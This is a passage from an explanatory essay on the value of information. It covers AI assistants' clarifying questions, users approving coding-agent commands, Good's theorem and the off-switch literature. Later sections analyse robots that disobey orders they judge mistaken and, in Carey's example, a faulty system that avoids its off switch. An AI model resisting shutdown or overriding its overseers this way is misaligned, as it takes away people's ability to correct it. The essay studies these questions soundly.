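3. Check the expert's accuracy on questions like this one, and compare it with the break-even accuracy for free advice. With the dealer available, that is 0.654. A mechanic with an accuracy of 0.6 isn't worth asking at any price, while one with 0.8 is worth considering.
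4. Subtract the fee and compare what is left with the alternatives. At a fee of 1, the mechanic with an accuracy of 0.8 leaves the buyer with 2.2, against 1.2 from the dealer. At a fee of 3, he leaves her with 0.2, and she should go to the dealer instead. If a trial is still possible, she should also consider asking first and trying the car only after a "good".
5. Count the future uses and repeat the comparison with the totals. If one answer at a fee of 3 covers two cars that she has to buy together, asking brings in 3.4 and the dealer 2.4, so she should ask after all. If she can buy the cars one at a time and afford one bad one, she should include the first purchase among the possible trials.

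## AI assistants that ask their users

Assistants built on language models often get ambiguous requests. "Book us a table for next Friday" could refer to this week's Friday or the one after. The assistant can act on its best guess or interrupt the user with a question. The user is the expert here, since only she knows what she meant. But she may misread the question, tap the first option to get it over with, or not have made up her mind.

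Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user meaning the 11th and 0.3 to her meaning the 18th. The right date has a payoff of 10 and the wrong date has a payoff of 0. Asking her a question reduces the payoff by 1 because it takes her time and attention. Guessing the 11th has an expected payoff of 7. Asking has a payoff of 9 if her answer is always right.

### Putting a price on a question

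Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this calculation into a procedure that a language model can follow during a conversation:

1. Take a list of possible meanings and have the model estimate the probability of each.
2. Find the action with the highest expected payoff. Here it is booking the 11th, with 7.
3. Have the model propose a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
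4. For each question, have the model predict what the user would reply under each meaning. Weighting these predictions by the probabilities from step 1 gives the chance of each reply.
5. Add each possible reply to the conversation in turn, have the model estimate the probabilities again, and find the best action's payoff. The average over the replies is 10 in this example.
6. Subtract the payoff from step 2 and a fixed charge for the user's effort. If the best question still has a positive value (here 10 − 7 − 1 = 2), ask it and start again. Otherwise, act.

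The procedure looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that help only in combination, like the car buyer's second and third opinions.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. The assistant had to guess which of 100 animals a player had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, or buy a product based on a request with some details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared the method with acting at once, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when it had asked enough, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

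Two games show why the stakes matter. In the animal game, the value-based method stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident but already had the right answer. A 90% threshold would have kept it asking until question 17. In the diagnosis game, confidence reached 90% at question 9, but in the wrong disease. The value-based method continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis.

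The table combines GPT-4.1's scores on animals and diagnoses. The published figures correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum score is 20 before deductions.

| Method | Score at 0.01 per question | Score at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when to stop | 10.26 | 2.89 |
| 90% confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| Always ten questions | 12.70 | 8.30 |
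| Always 20 on animals and ten on diagnoses | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 |

The value-based method did best at the higher charge, but at the lower one it did worse than asking as many questions as the game allowed. When the charge rose fivefold, the number of questions it asked per animal fell only from 11.8 to 11.5.

With Gemini, over a wider range of charges, the method beat the best tuned alternative by 1.36 at a charge of 0.05. At 0.10 it lost by 1.38 to 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities this shouldn't happen on average, because the method would ask only questions worth more than their charge. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

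Step 4 could allow for users who make mistakes, because it needs the probability of each reply under each meaning, like the tables for the four mechanics. But the prompt for diseases asks for a single "Yes" or "No" based on the typical symptoms, so it doesn't allow for a patient who misremembers. In the booking example, asking a user who picks the wrong date one time in four raises the payoff only from 7 to 7.5, so the question isn't worth its charge of 1. An assistant that assumes perfect answers would still expect a net gain of 2 and ask.

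### Rewarding information

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The agent changes orders and flight bookings with software tools, and after each step the small model can put a question to the customer. Its reward in training is

average log-probability of the customer's true goal after the exchange − the same average before it

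The averages are per token (a word or part of a word) of a written description of the goal. In one example, a customer wanted to exchange sneakers and use a gift card. Asking whether she still wanted the exchange scored −0.05, because she only repeated herself. Asking how she wanted to pay got the gift card's number and scored 0.65, so each token of the description became almost twice as probable.

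Staying silent earns a reward of 0. The reward doesn't account for the customer's time or the stakes, so a trivial detail can earn as much as one that prevents an expensive mistake.

On 165 tasks with five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training, the success rate fell slightly to 23.0%, even though it asked 2.6 questions per task. One of the agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained model and 18% when the customer explained everything at the start. Unclear requests therefore caused few of that agent's failures.

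Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions the agent could ask. Success rose up to an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra conversation distracted the agent.

### Acting first and accepting corrections

Sometimes the assistant can act on its guess and let the user correct it. In the booking example, if the user always notices a wrong date and correcting it reduces the payoff by 2, acting first has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4, compared with 9 for asking.

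*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this option into a method called REVOIR. In the paper's question-answering test, REVOIR lists five possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then compares the value of acting, including what a correction would add, with the value of the best of five questions. Messages carry no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

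The test used ambiguous factual questions, with answers scored from 0 to 1. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR running on a small model scored 0.57 with an average of 3.6 questions and corrections. A version that sought information for its own sake scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. There was little room for improvement, since answering without asking the user anything scored 0.49 and a model that had seen the reference answer scored 0.62.

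The second test involved cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

One result favoured hedging. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had time to reason, it got better scores by answering directly than any of the asking methods did with the same model. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring took nothing off for length. (The same hedge would be awkward for a restaurant booking, because someone would have to cancel the spare table.)

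Acting first works only if users notice mistakes. In a pilot study reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each reviewed one recommendation that broke a stated requirement and another that contained a factual error. Six noticed the broken requirement and one noticed the factual error. If the user noticed a wrong booking as rarely as the participants noticed the broken requirement, acting first would be worth about 7.7 instead of 9.4, and asking would be better.

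Asking can also make users less careful afterwards. In the main experiment, half of the 180 participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation, and the others got the recommendation straight away. Those who answered questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the plan they had been asked about than in other parts. So the benefit of a question has to be weighed against the mistakes that a less careful user will miss.

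### Simulated users who are nearly always right

Most tests of clarifying questions use a language model to play the user. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering test, the simulated user knows the true intention, answers strictly from it, and calls a question irrelevant if the intention doesn't determine the answer. Nine people checked the simulation by reading conversations and judging whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They didn't check whether a real person would have answered the clarifying questions correctly.

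Deng and colleagues' simulated customer also works from the true goal, and is instructed not to invent facts and to say "I don't remember" when a detail is missing. They had to make this customer less helpful for training because the original version revealed more of the goal when asked "Is there any additional information?", so the model learned to keep asking that. They acknowledge that real users may give noisy or incomplete answers. Dong and colleagues report no test with deliberately wrong answers.

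Other tests make similar assumptions. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user gives a stored correct answer if the assistant's question matches a reference question, and otherwise replies "irrelevant". *AppWorld-UL* (2026) presents its simulated user as reliable because a manual review found only 4 incorrect replies out of 312. Reliable users make it easier to isolate the assistant's failures, such as asking several questions at once and mixing up the answers. But tests that use only reliable users can't show how the assistant copes with a user who is mistaken, careless or undecided.

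Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an inattentive user, who replied with phrases such as "I don't remember exactly" between 20% and 90% of the time. REVOIR still performed well while simpler prompting methods got worse, but these replies were abstentions rather than wrong answers.

Few experiments test assistants with users who give wrong answers. One exception is *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which simulates users who contradict themselves or give false information. Under its design, the assistant should generally ask such users again before acting.

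*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated users of different quality. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, the weakest simulated user's reply matched its own intention only once, while a stronger one's matched every time. With the weakest user, the assistant asked about 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% in the main version. Its answers after asking were also worse, with an F1 score of 0.54 against 0.77. The likely explanation is that good questions often got useless replies, so training gave the assistant little reason to ask them. None of these studies measures how often real users answer clarifying questions wrongly.

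### Questions and approvals in everyday use

Anthropic has studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. It offers a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and clarifies a vague request in 13%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the agent pauses to ask more often than people interrupt it.

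Coding agents also ask for permission before running commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. When it does ask, users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

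Most commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test their attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one approval request in each with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported its decision to replace most requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But other evidence supports the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the command's effects clear. *Let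 the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily from trust.

An approval carries very little information when people give it almost regardless of what they are approving. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous and that people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. (These rates come from different groups, so the result is only a rough guide.) By Bayes' rule, an approval lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.89%. Late in a session, when people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, an approval lowers the probability only to 0.98%.

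Refusals are more informative but rare, and some block useful work. At these rates, the review prevents more harm than it causes only if a dangerous command does at least 22 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Late in a session, the threshold rises to about 59 times. Neither figure includes the user's time.

The format of a request seems to affect how much an assistant can learn from the reply. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual commands. A reply that is "yes" 97% of the time can supply at most 0.19 bits of information, while one that is "yes" 61% of the time can supply up to 0.96 bits if people choose carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves users essentially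 guessing.

It is less clear whether answers to clarifying questions get worse as quickly as approvals do. Simulated users don't get tired, and Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the twentieth question as to the first, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If the user's accuracy in the booking example fell from 0.95 to 0.75 during a long session, the value of the same question would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. An assistant should therefore account for fatigue in its estimate of the user's accuracy as well as in the penalty.

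### What a designer should record

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, recommend keeping a record of every occasion on which an assistant could have stepped in, including those when it stayed silent. The record should include:

- what the assistant could see, what it did and how confident it was
- the probability that it would choose that action
- whether the user saw, accepted, rejected or undid the result
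- what happened later, and who or what judged the outcome

To estimate how accurate users' answers are, a designer should record each question's wording, the order of its options, the user's reply, the response time and the number of questions already asked in the session. The designer can then check whether users tend to pick the first option or become less accurate as the session goes on.

The designer then needs something to compare the replies with. Acceptance isn't enough, because a high acceptance rate may reflect easy users or persuasive defaults, as Tang and colleagues point out. Later corrections are better evidence, but users miss many mistakes. An occasional question with a known answer measures accuracy directly. The assistant can also repeat a question later with the options reversed. If two-option answers match 90% of the time and the errors are independent, accuracy is about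 0.95. But repetition won't reveal a persistent misunderstanding, and a change of mind will look like a mistake.

An assistant that asks only when a request is unclear learns how accurate its users' answers are only for unclear requests. To learn about clear ones too, it can ask about a small random share of them and give those answers more weight. Suppose it asks about every unclear request and one in 20 clear requests, and gets 80 right answers out of 100 on the unclear requests and 49 out of 50 on the clear ones. The raw average is 0.86. Counting each answer about a clear request 20 times gives 0.96, which is the accuracy to expect if it asked about everything. The designer should still keep the two groups separate, because the relevant figure for deciding whether to ask about the next unclear request is 0.80.

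## When a noisy expert is worse than none

A weak answer is often worthless, but listening to it can't lower an agent's expected payoff if the answer is free and the agent handles it correctly. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. When any one of the proof's assumptions fails, an expert can leave the agent worse off.

### Good's theorem

Others saw the result before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the result.

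The proof is short. Let a₀ be the action that the agent would take without an answer.

1. After each possible reply, the agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that reply. This is at least as good as a₀, because a₀ is still available.
2. Average both sides over the replies, weighted by their probabilities. The agent's expected payoff with the answer is at least the average payoff of a₀.
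3. The average payoff of a₀ is what the agent expected from it at the start, because the probabilities after the replies average out to the prior.

The value of the answer is therefore never negative, and it is positive if some possible reply would make another action strictly better than a₀.

The theorem holds even when the answer doesn't settle the question. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves for evidence that only makes a claim more or less probable, and then shows that the theorem requires very little beyond the agent trusting its own future beliefs. If the car buyer supposes that she will end up 86% sure the car is good, then on that supposition she should be 86% sure now.

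The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The answer is free, in time and attention as well as money.
- Asking doesn't change the situation or the available actions.
- The agent updates by Bayes' rule, using the right table for the expert.
- The agent then takes the best action, and may ignore the answer.
- The agent has a single probability for each state and judges actions by their expected payoff.

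As Wheeler notes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Bayesian lore explains away apparent exceptions to the theorem as hidden costs of learning. That works for a question that annoys a user, but it poorly describes an agent that believes the wrong expert. The theorem also concerns the agent's *own* expectation. An agent with the wrong table will still expect to gain from listening, but may lose on average every time it listens.

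Skyrms gives examples of some of the failures. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and shortly before then he lights it to make sure it is dry. His test was accurate, but it used up the match. In another example, a prisoner expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment reveals. He should refuse to look at the result, because he can't trust what he will believe afterwards.

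The theorem also depends on how the agent calculates expected payoffs. Good used a theory in which the probabilities of the states are the same whichever action the agent takes. Evidential decision theory instead rates an action by the payoff the agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. Skyrms shows the difference with Newcomb's problem, which involves a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

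Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box and expects $900,000. Someone then offers the agent a free look inside it, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. After looking, the agent will take both boxes whatever the opaque one contains, since that adds $1,000. But taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so looking lowers the agent's expected payoff to $101,000, and the agent refuses the offer.

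### Trusting an expert too much

The most common failure is misjudging the expert's accuracy. If the car buyer believes her mechanic's accuracy is 0.8, she buys only when he says "good". Her average payoff is 14q − 8, where q is his true accuracy.

| True accuracy | If she believes it is 0.8 | If she knows the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −3.8 | 1.8 |
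| 0.1 | −6.6 | 4.6 |

At an accuracy of 0.5, the mechanic's verdict is no better than a coin toss. She buys half of the cars he sees, whatever their condition, and loses 2 on each purchase on average. She therefore loses an average of 1 per car he sees, even before paying him, compared with 0 if she had not consulted him.

Trusting the mechanic too little is usually safer than trusting him too much. If the buyer mistakes a mechanic with an accuracy of 0.8 for a guesser, she ignores him and gets 0. She misses a gain of 3.2, but she is no worse off than without him. She does worse only if she trusts him so little that she acts on the opposite of his verdicts, which would bring her average payoff down to −5.2. Being unsure of his accuracy does no harm in itself, as long as she uses the average of the accuracies he might have.

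Small overestimates of a mechanic's accuracy matter more when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a bad car costs her 80 instead of 20. She should then follow a "good" only from a mechanic whose accuracy is above about 0.84. If she believes his accuracy is 0.9 but it is really 0.8, following him gives her an average of 4.8 − 6.4 = −1.6.

Counting the same evidence twice has the same effect. Suppose she reads the car's service record herself and correctly treats it as having an accuracy of 0.8. If the record looks good, she is 86% sure of the car, which isn't enough to justify buying it at these stakes. Then an AI adviser that has read the same record also says "good". If she treats this as independent evidence, her odds rise from 6 to 1 to 24 to 1, and she buys. The free second opinion adds no information, but it lowers her average payoff from 0 to −1.6.

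Researchers call this mistake correlation neglect. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) cites radiology experiments by Agarwal and colleagues as part of the research on it. A radiologist who studies the same scan as an AI program is in the buyer's position, because the radiologist already has much of the program's evidence.

In the experiments by Anthropic and by Zheng and colleagues, many people accepted dangerous commands or wrong recommendations, which is also evidence of overtrust. But everyone in these experiments worked with an AI assistant, so we can't tell from them whether the same people would have done better alone.

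### The off-switch game

An agent that hands over the decision gives up the freedom to ignore the answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice for a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot has an action in mind with a value of U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

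- It can act immediately, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either permits it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better if U might be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same reasoning applies to free information. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive, and a robot that shares her goals has no reason to act against that decision.

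Real people make mistakes. The paper models a "noisily rational" human, who permits an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

When β is close to 0, she almost always decides correctly. As β grows, her decisions depend less on U, until she is choosing at random. For any given β, she is more likely to be right when more is at stake.

Suppose a purchasing program acts for the car buyer. Buying the car is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The buyer can see which value is correct but sometimes presses the wrong button.

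| β | Permits a good purchase | Permits a bad purchase | Expected payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 5.14 |
| 20 | 62% | 27% | 1.58 |
| 55 | 55% | 41% | About 0 |
| Infinite | 50% | 50% | −1 |

The program can always get 0 by switching itself off, so waiting is worthwhile only while β is below about 55. Above that, the buyer's decisions still contain a little information, but the program can't use it selectively. If it could treat her reply as advice, it could expect at least 0.

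The noisily rational model gives a favorable picture of humans because it assumes they rarely make serious mistakes. If every payoff in the example were ten times as large, a buyer with a β of 55 would permit 86% of good purchases and under 3% of bad ones. The people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's test didn't behave this way, but they had little of their own at stake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an exact formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two choices is

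Δ = σ² × (average slope of the human's permission curve) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how strongly her decisions respond to the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it for reasons unrelated to that value. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain enough, and her decisions are informative enough, for the first term to be larger.

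A confident robot gains very little by waiting for a human's decision. If it expects the action to be worth 5 with a standard deviation of 10, waiting for a perfectly rational human adds about 2 to its expected payoff. With a standard deviation of 2, waiting adds only 0.004. If the human pressed the wrong button just 1% of the time, her mistakes would lower the more confident robot's expected payoff by about 0.05, more than ten times what it could gain from a perfectly rational human. A robot that is completely certain of the action's value, U, should wait only if the human never makes mistakes.

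Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't understand a fault or respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at picking good actions, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

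### Five numbers and a conversation

The bell curve and the noisily rational human are convenient assumptions, and the result doesn't need either of them. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, prove that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the human's probability of deciding correctly in each case. The expected payoff from waiting is

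P(good) × P(permits | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(permits | bad) × average loss

For a buyer who is right with probability q about good and bad cars alike, this is 6q − 8(1 − q), or 14q − 8, the same formula as for the buyer who trusts her mechanic too much. An agent that has handed over control gets the same payoff as one that believes whatever it hears, because neither can discard a bad answer.

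By the same formula, waiting is better than acting immediately if the losses that the human prevents outweigh the gains that she blocks. With q = 0.5, she prevents an average loss of 4 and blocks an average gain of 3. So waiting for a human who answers at random is still better than buying every car, though not better than buying none.

Wängberg and colleagues represent a human who decides wrongly as someone trying to minimise her own payoff. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find this counterintuitive and object that the robot in that model never learns what the human wants. In their own model, the human first sends the robot a message about her preferences. For example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates her taste from the comparisons. It can then cook a new recipe, keep to the old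 one or let her decide.

Most of the earlier conclusions still hold. Letting the human decide is always best if she decides perfectly and the robot is uncertain, and never best if she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty. When each message carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty won't consult even a perfect human, because it would learn nothing from her answer.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the human sent 30 noisy comparisons and the robot used one of four methods to estimate her taste. With a method that produced only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, the robot never let her decide. With the three methods that also estimated their own uncertainty, it sometimes did, and its decisions were similar across all three. The first result follows from the proof, but the similarity among the other three methods is useful because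 the least demanding one takes much less computation than the most exact.

The paper counts any decision not to consult the human as disabling the off switch. This is a strong reading, because a robot may cook without asking and still stop when someone tells it to.

### Whether to obey

In the off-switch game the human decides only once, but over many decisions a robot can learn from her orders and start to detect which ones are mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then does what seems best. They prove that the second robot does at least as well as the first on average in every round if its model is correct. The two do equally well only if the human never makes mistakes.

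Suppose the owner of a coffee machine always prefers coffee to tea but presses the wrong button one morning in five. A machine that obeys her makes the right drink 80% of the time. After a few weeks, a machine that learns could make the right drink every time by ignoring her requests for tea.

Obedience therefore trades off against performance. In the long run, the learning robot follows only the orders that are right. It gains most from a human who makes many mistakes, but it takes longer to learn from her because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants.

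This advantage depends on the model being right. Suppose instead that the owner presses the right button 95% of the time, and that she wants tea on the 15% of mornings when she has a sore throat. The machine's model doesn't include sore throats. Because she usually orders coffee, the machine treats her tea orders as mistakes and always makes coffee. That is right on 85% of mornings, whereas obeying her would have been right on 95%.

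Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions. A robot whose model left out features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than the one that always obeyed. They conclude that including too many features is much safer than including too few.

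Misjudging how often the human errs need not matter as much. One of their robots has no prior and picks the preferences under which the orders it has seen are most likely. With the wrong β, it misjudges how strong her preferences are but still ranks the actions in the same order, so its behavior doesn't change. A fully Bayesian robot does best when its model is perfect, but it is more fragile. It weighs the orders against its prior, so a wrong β makes it give them the wrong weight.

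As a safeguard, they also propose that the robot obey for an initial period, such as ten orders, and check whether it would have chosen to follow each order if it had received no earlier ones. A robot with a good model would nearly always have done so. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this improved the performance of robots whose models were missing features, without worsening that of the others.

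### When the agent is wrong about itself

A robot that decides when to obey has to judge both the human's errors and its own. Suppose the purchasing program assigns a probability of 0.95 to the car being good, when the correct figure is 0.6. It calculates that buying immediately is worth 8.5 and that waiting for a buyer with a β of 5 is worth 8.35, because she would block some good purchases, so it buys without asking. The true expected payoff is −2 for buying and 5.14 for waiting. The program judged the buyer's reliability correctly, but it didn't ask her because it was overconfident about the car.

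Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that this is a serious flaw, because people need an off switch most when something in the system has gone wrong. In one example, a risky action has a payoff of either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action has a payoff of 1. The human knows which payoff the risky action has. The system's program is correct with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 a programmer has made a sign error that makes it calculate the −50 as +54.

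The faulty system prefers the risky action whatever the human says, because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54. In 5% of cases the true payoff is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if the system earned the maximum of 2 in every other case, its average would be −0.6.

Carey then adds an off switch the human can use after the system has chosen the risky action but before the payoff arrives. The switch doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty system expects 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it carries on. The system is uncertain about the human's preferences, as the off-switch game requires, but every preference it considers possible supports the wrong action.

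If the programmers hard-code the system to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one. The average payoff rises to 0.9. But a system that can avoid the switch will do so, and typical remedies fail:

- A large reward for shutting down leads the system to shut down even when it is working properly, for an average payoff of 0.
- A reward equal to what the system expects from continuing works if avoiding the switch has a small cost. If avoiding it brings a small benefit, perhaps because the system can reuse its parts, the system avoids it.

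The initial period of obedience isn't a complete safeguard either. Carey describes a system that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It correctly predicts every time that the human will choose an action with that label, so it treats its model as highly accurate and then takes the bad action forever.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that people can verify separately and that keeps working when the rest of the system is wrong. The system should also have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

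The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a system's willingness to ignore some shutdown commands is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey does. But Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are better, so the remaining disagreement is about how much an off switch should depend on the system's beliefs. In Carey's example, disobeying can gain at most 1 over the safe action and can lose about 51. With these stakes, a system should override its human only if its chance of being wrong is less than about 2%, and a system with a sign error can't estimate that chance.

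### Accurate advice that stops further checks

All of these agents made mistakes or gave up control. Chen and colleagues show that advice can make decisions worse even when it is accurate and the recipient reasons perfectly, because it changes how much else she finds out.

In their main example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be in one of three states.

| State | Probability | Payoff from treating |
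|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.3 | 1 |
| Treatment would do harm | 0.6 | −3 |
| Severe | 0.1 | 3 |

Not treating always has a payoff of 0. Before deciding, the doctor can run any test, which lowers her payoff by 1 for each nat of uncertainty it removes.

Without advice, she gains by running a moderately informative test. Chen and colleagues calculate an average payoff of 0.364 from her decisions. The test costs her 0.244, which leaves 0.120.

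Now she has a free AI program that detects without error whether the patient is severe. If so, she treats immediately. If not, the patient is low-risk with probability 1/3, and treatment would do harm with probability 2/3. A perfect test would now gain her 1/3 on average but cost 0.64, and no cheaper test is worth its cost either, so she sends the patient home untested. Her decisions now have an average payoff of 0.1 × 3 = 0.300, 17.6% lower than before. But she spends nothing on tests, so her own net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300.

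The loss comes entirely from low-risk patients.

| State | Share treated without advice | Share treated with advice | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44% | 0% | −0.133 |
| Treatment would do harm | 1.4% | 0% | +0.026 |
| Severe | 86% | 100% | +0.043 |

Without advice, the chance of finding a severe case justified testing, and the tests also found many of the low-risk patients who would benefit. The program removed the main reason to test but did not supply all the information the tests had provided.

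Good's theorem still holds for the doctor, who is better off with the advice. Her patients are not better off, because they bear the consequences of her decision but gain nothing from the effort she saves on tests. A hospital would favor the program if it counted her saved effort as a benefit, but not if it looked only at patient outcomes.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers decision quality in this way when there are only two states and a test's cost is the average amount by which it reduces some measure of uncertainty. To see why, suppose further investigation costs the car buyer 10 per nat. Her best plan is then the same from any starting probability between about 0.33 and 0.91. She investigates until her probability reaches one of those two values, and buys only at the higher one. Outside that range, she doesn't investigate.

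The average payoff of her decisions, before the cost of investigating, is therefore zero up to a probability of 0.33, rises in a straight line to 0.91 and then rises more steeply. Free advice replaces her starting probability with two or more possible ones whose average equals it. Because the curve never bends downwards, the average payoff across those probabilities is never below the payoff at the starting one. At a starting probability of 0.6, her decisions are worth 3.37 without advice and 3.71 if the mechanic with an accuracy of 0.8 first gives her his opinion for free.

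With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle. Advice can move the doctor's belief towards certainty, away from it, or sideways to a point where the remaining question isn't worth investigating.

The assumption about costs matters even with two states. Suppose the buyer's only option for further investigation is a perfect inspection at a flat fee of 3.5. Without advice she takes it, and her decisions are worth 6, or 2.5 after the fee. If the mechanic first says "good" or "bad" for free, either answer makes her sure enough that the inspection is no longer worth the fee. She skips it, and her decisions are worth 3.2, so she gains 0.7 overall. But a passenger who benefits from her decisions without paying the fee would prefer that she hadn't asked him.

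Advice can also redirect effort instead of stopping it. Another of Chen and colleagues' examples has three urgent categories and a routine one. Advice that makes the routine category more likely draws some of the decision maker's attention away from telling the urgent ones apart. Decision quality falls by only 0.6%, from 4.594 to 4.567.

More accurate advice does not always fix the problem. Wherever harmful advice is possible, Chen and colleagues can construct a series of increasingly informative advisers for which decision quality first falls and then rises. In the medical example, a program that identified all three states would raise decision quality to 0.6, but one that only partly distinguished them may lead to worse decisions than having no program. Making advice easier to interpret can lower decision quality for the same reason.

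Whether advice can lower the doctor's own net payoff depends on how the cost of tests is calculated. Her net payoff never falls when tests cost a fixed amount per nat, but Chen and colleagues found an example using another measure of uncertainty in which both decision quality and net payoff fall. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the cost of a test in their model depends on the doctor's beliefs, and advice that changes those beliefs can make her later tests more expensive.

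### Agents without a single probability

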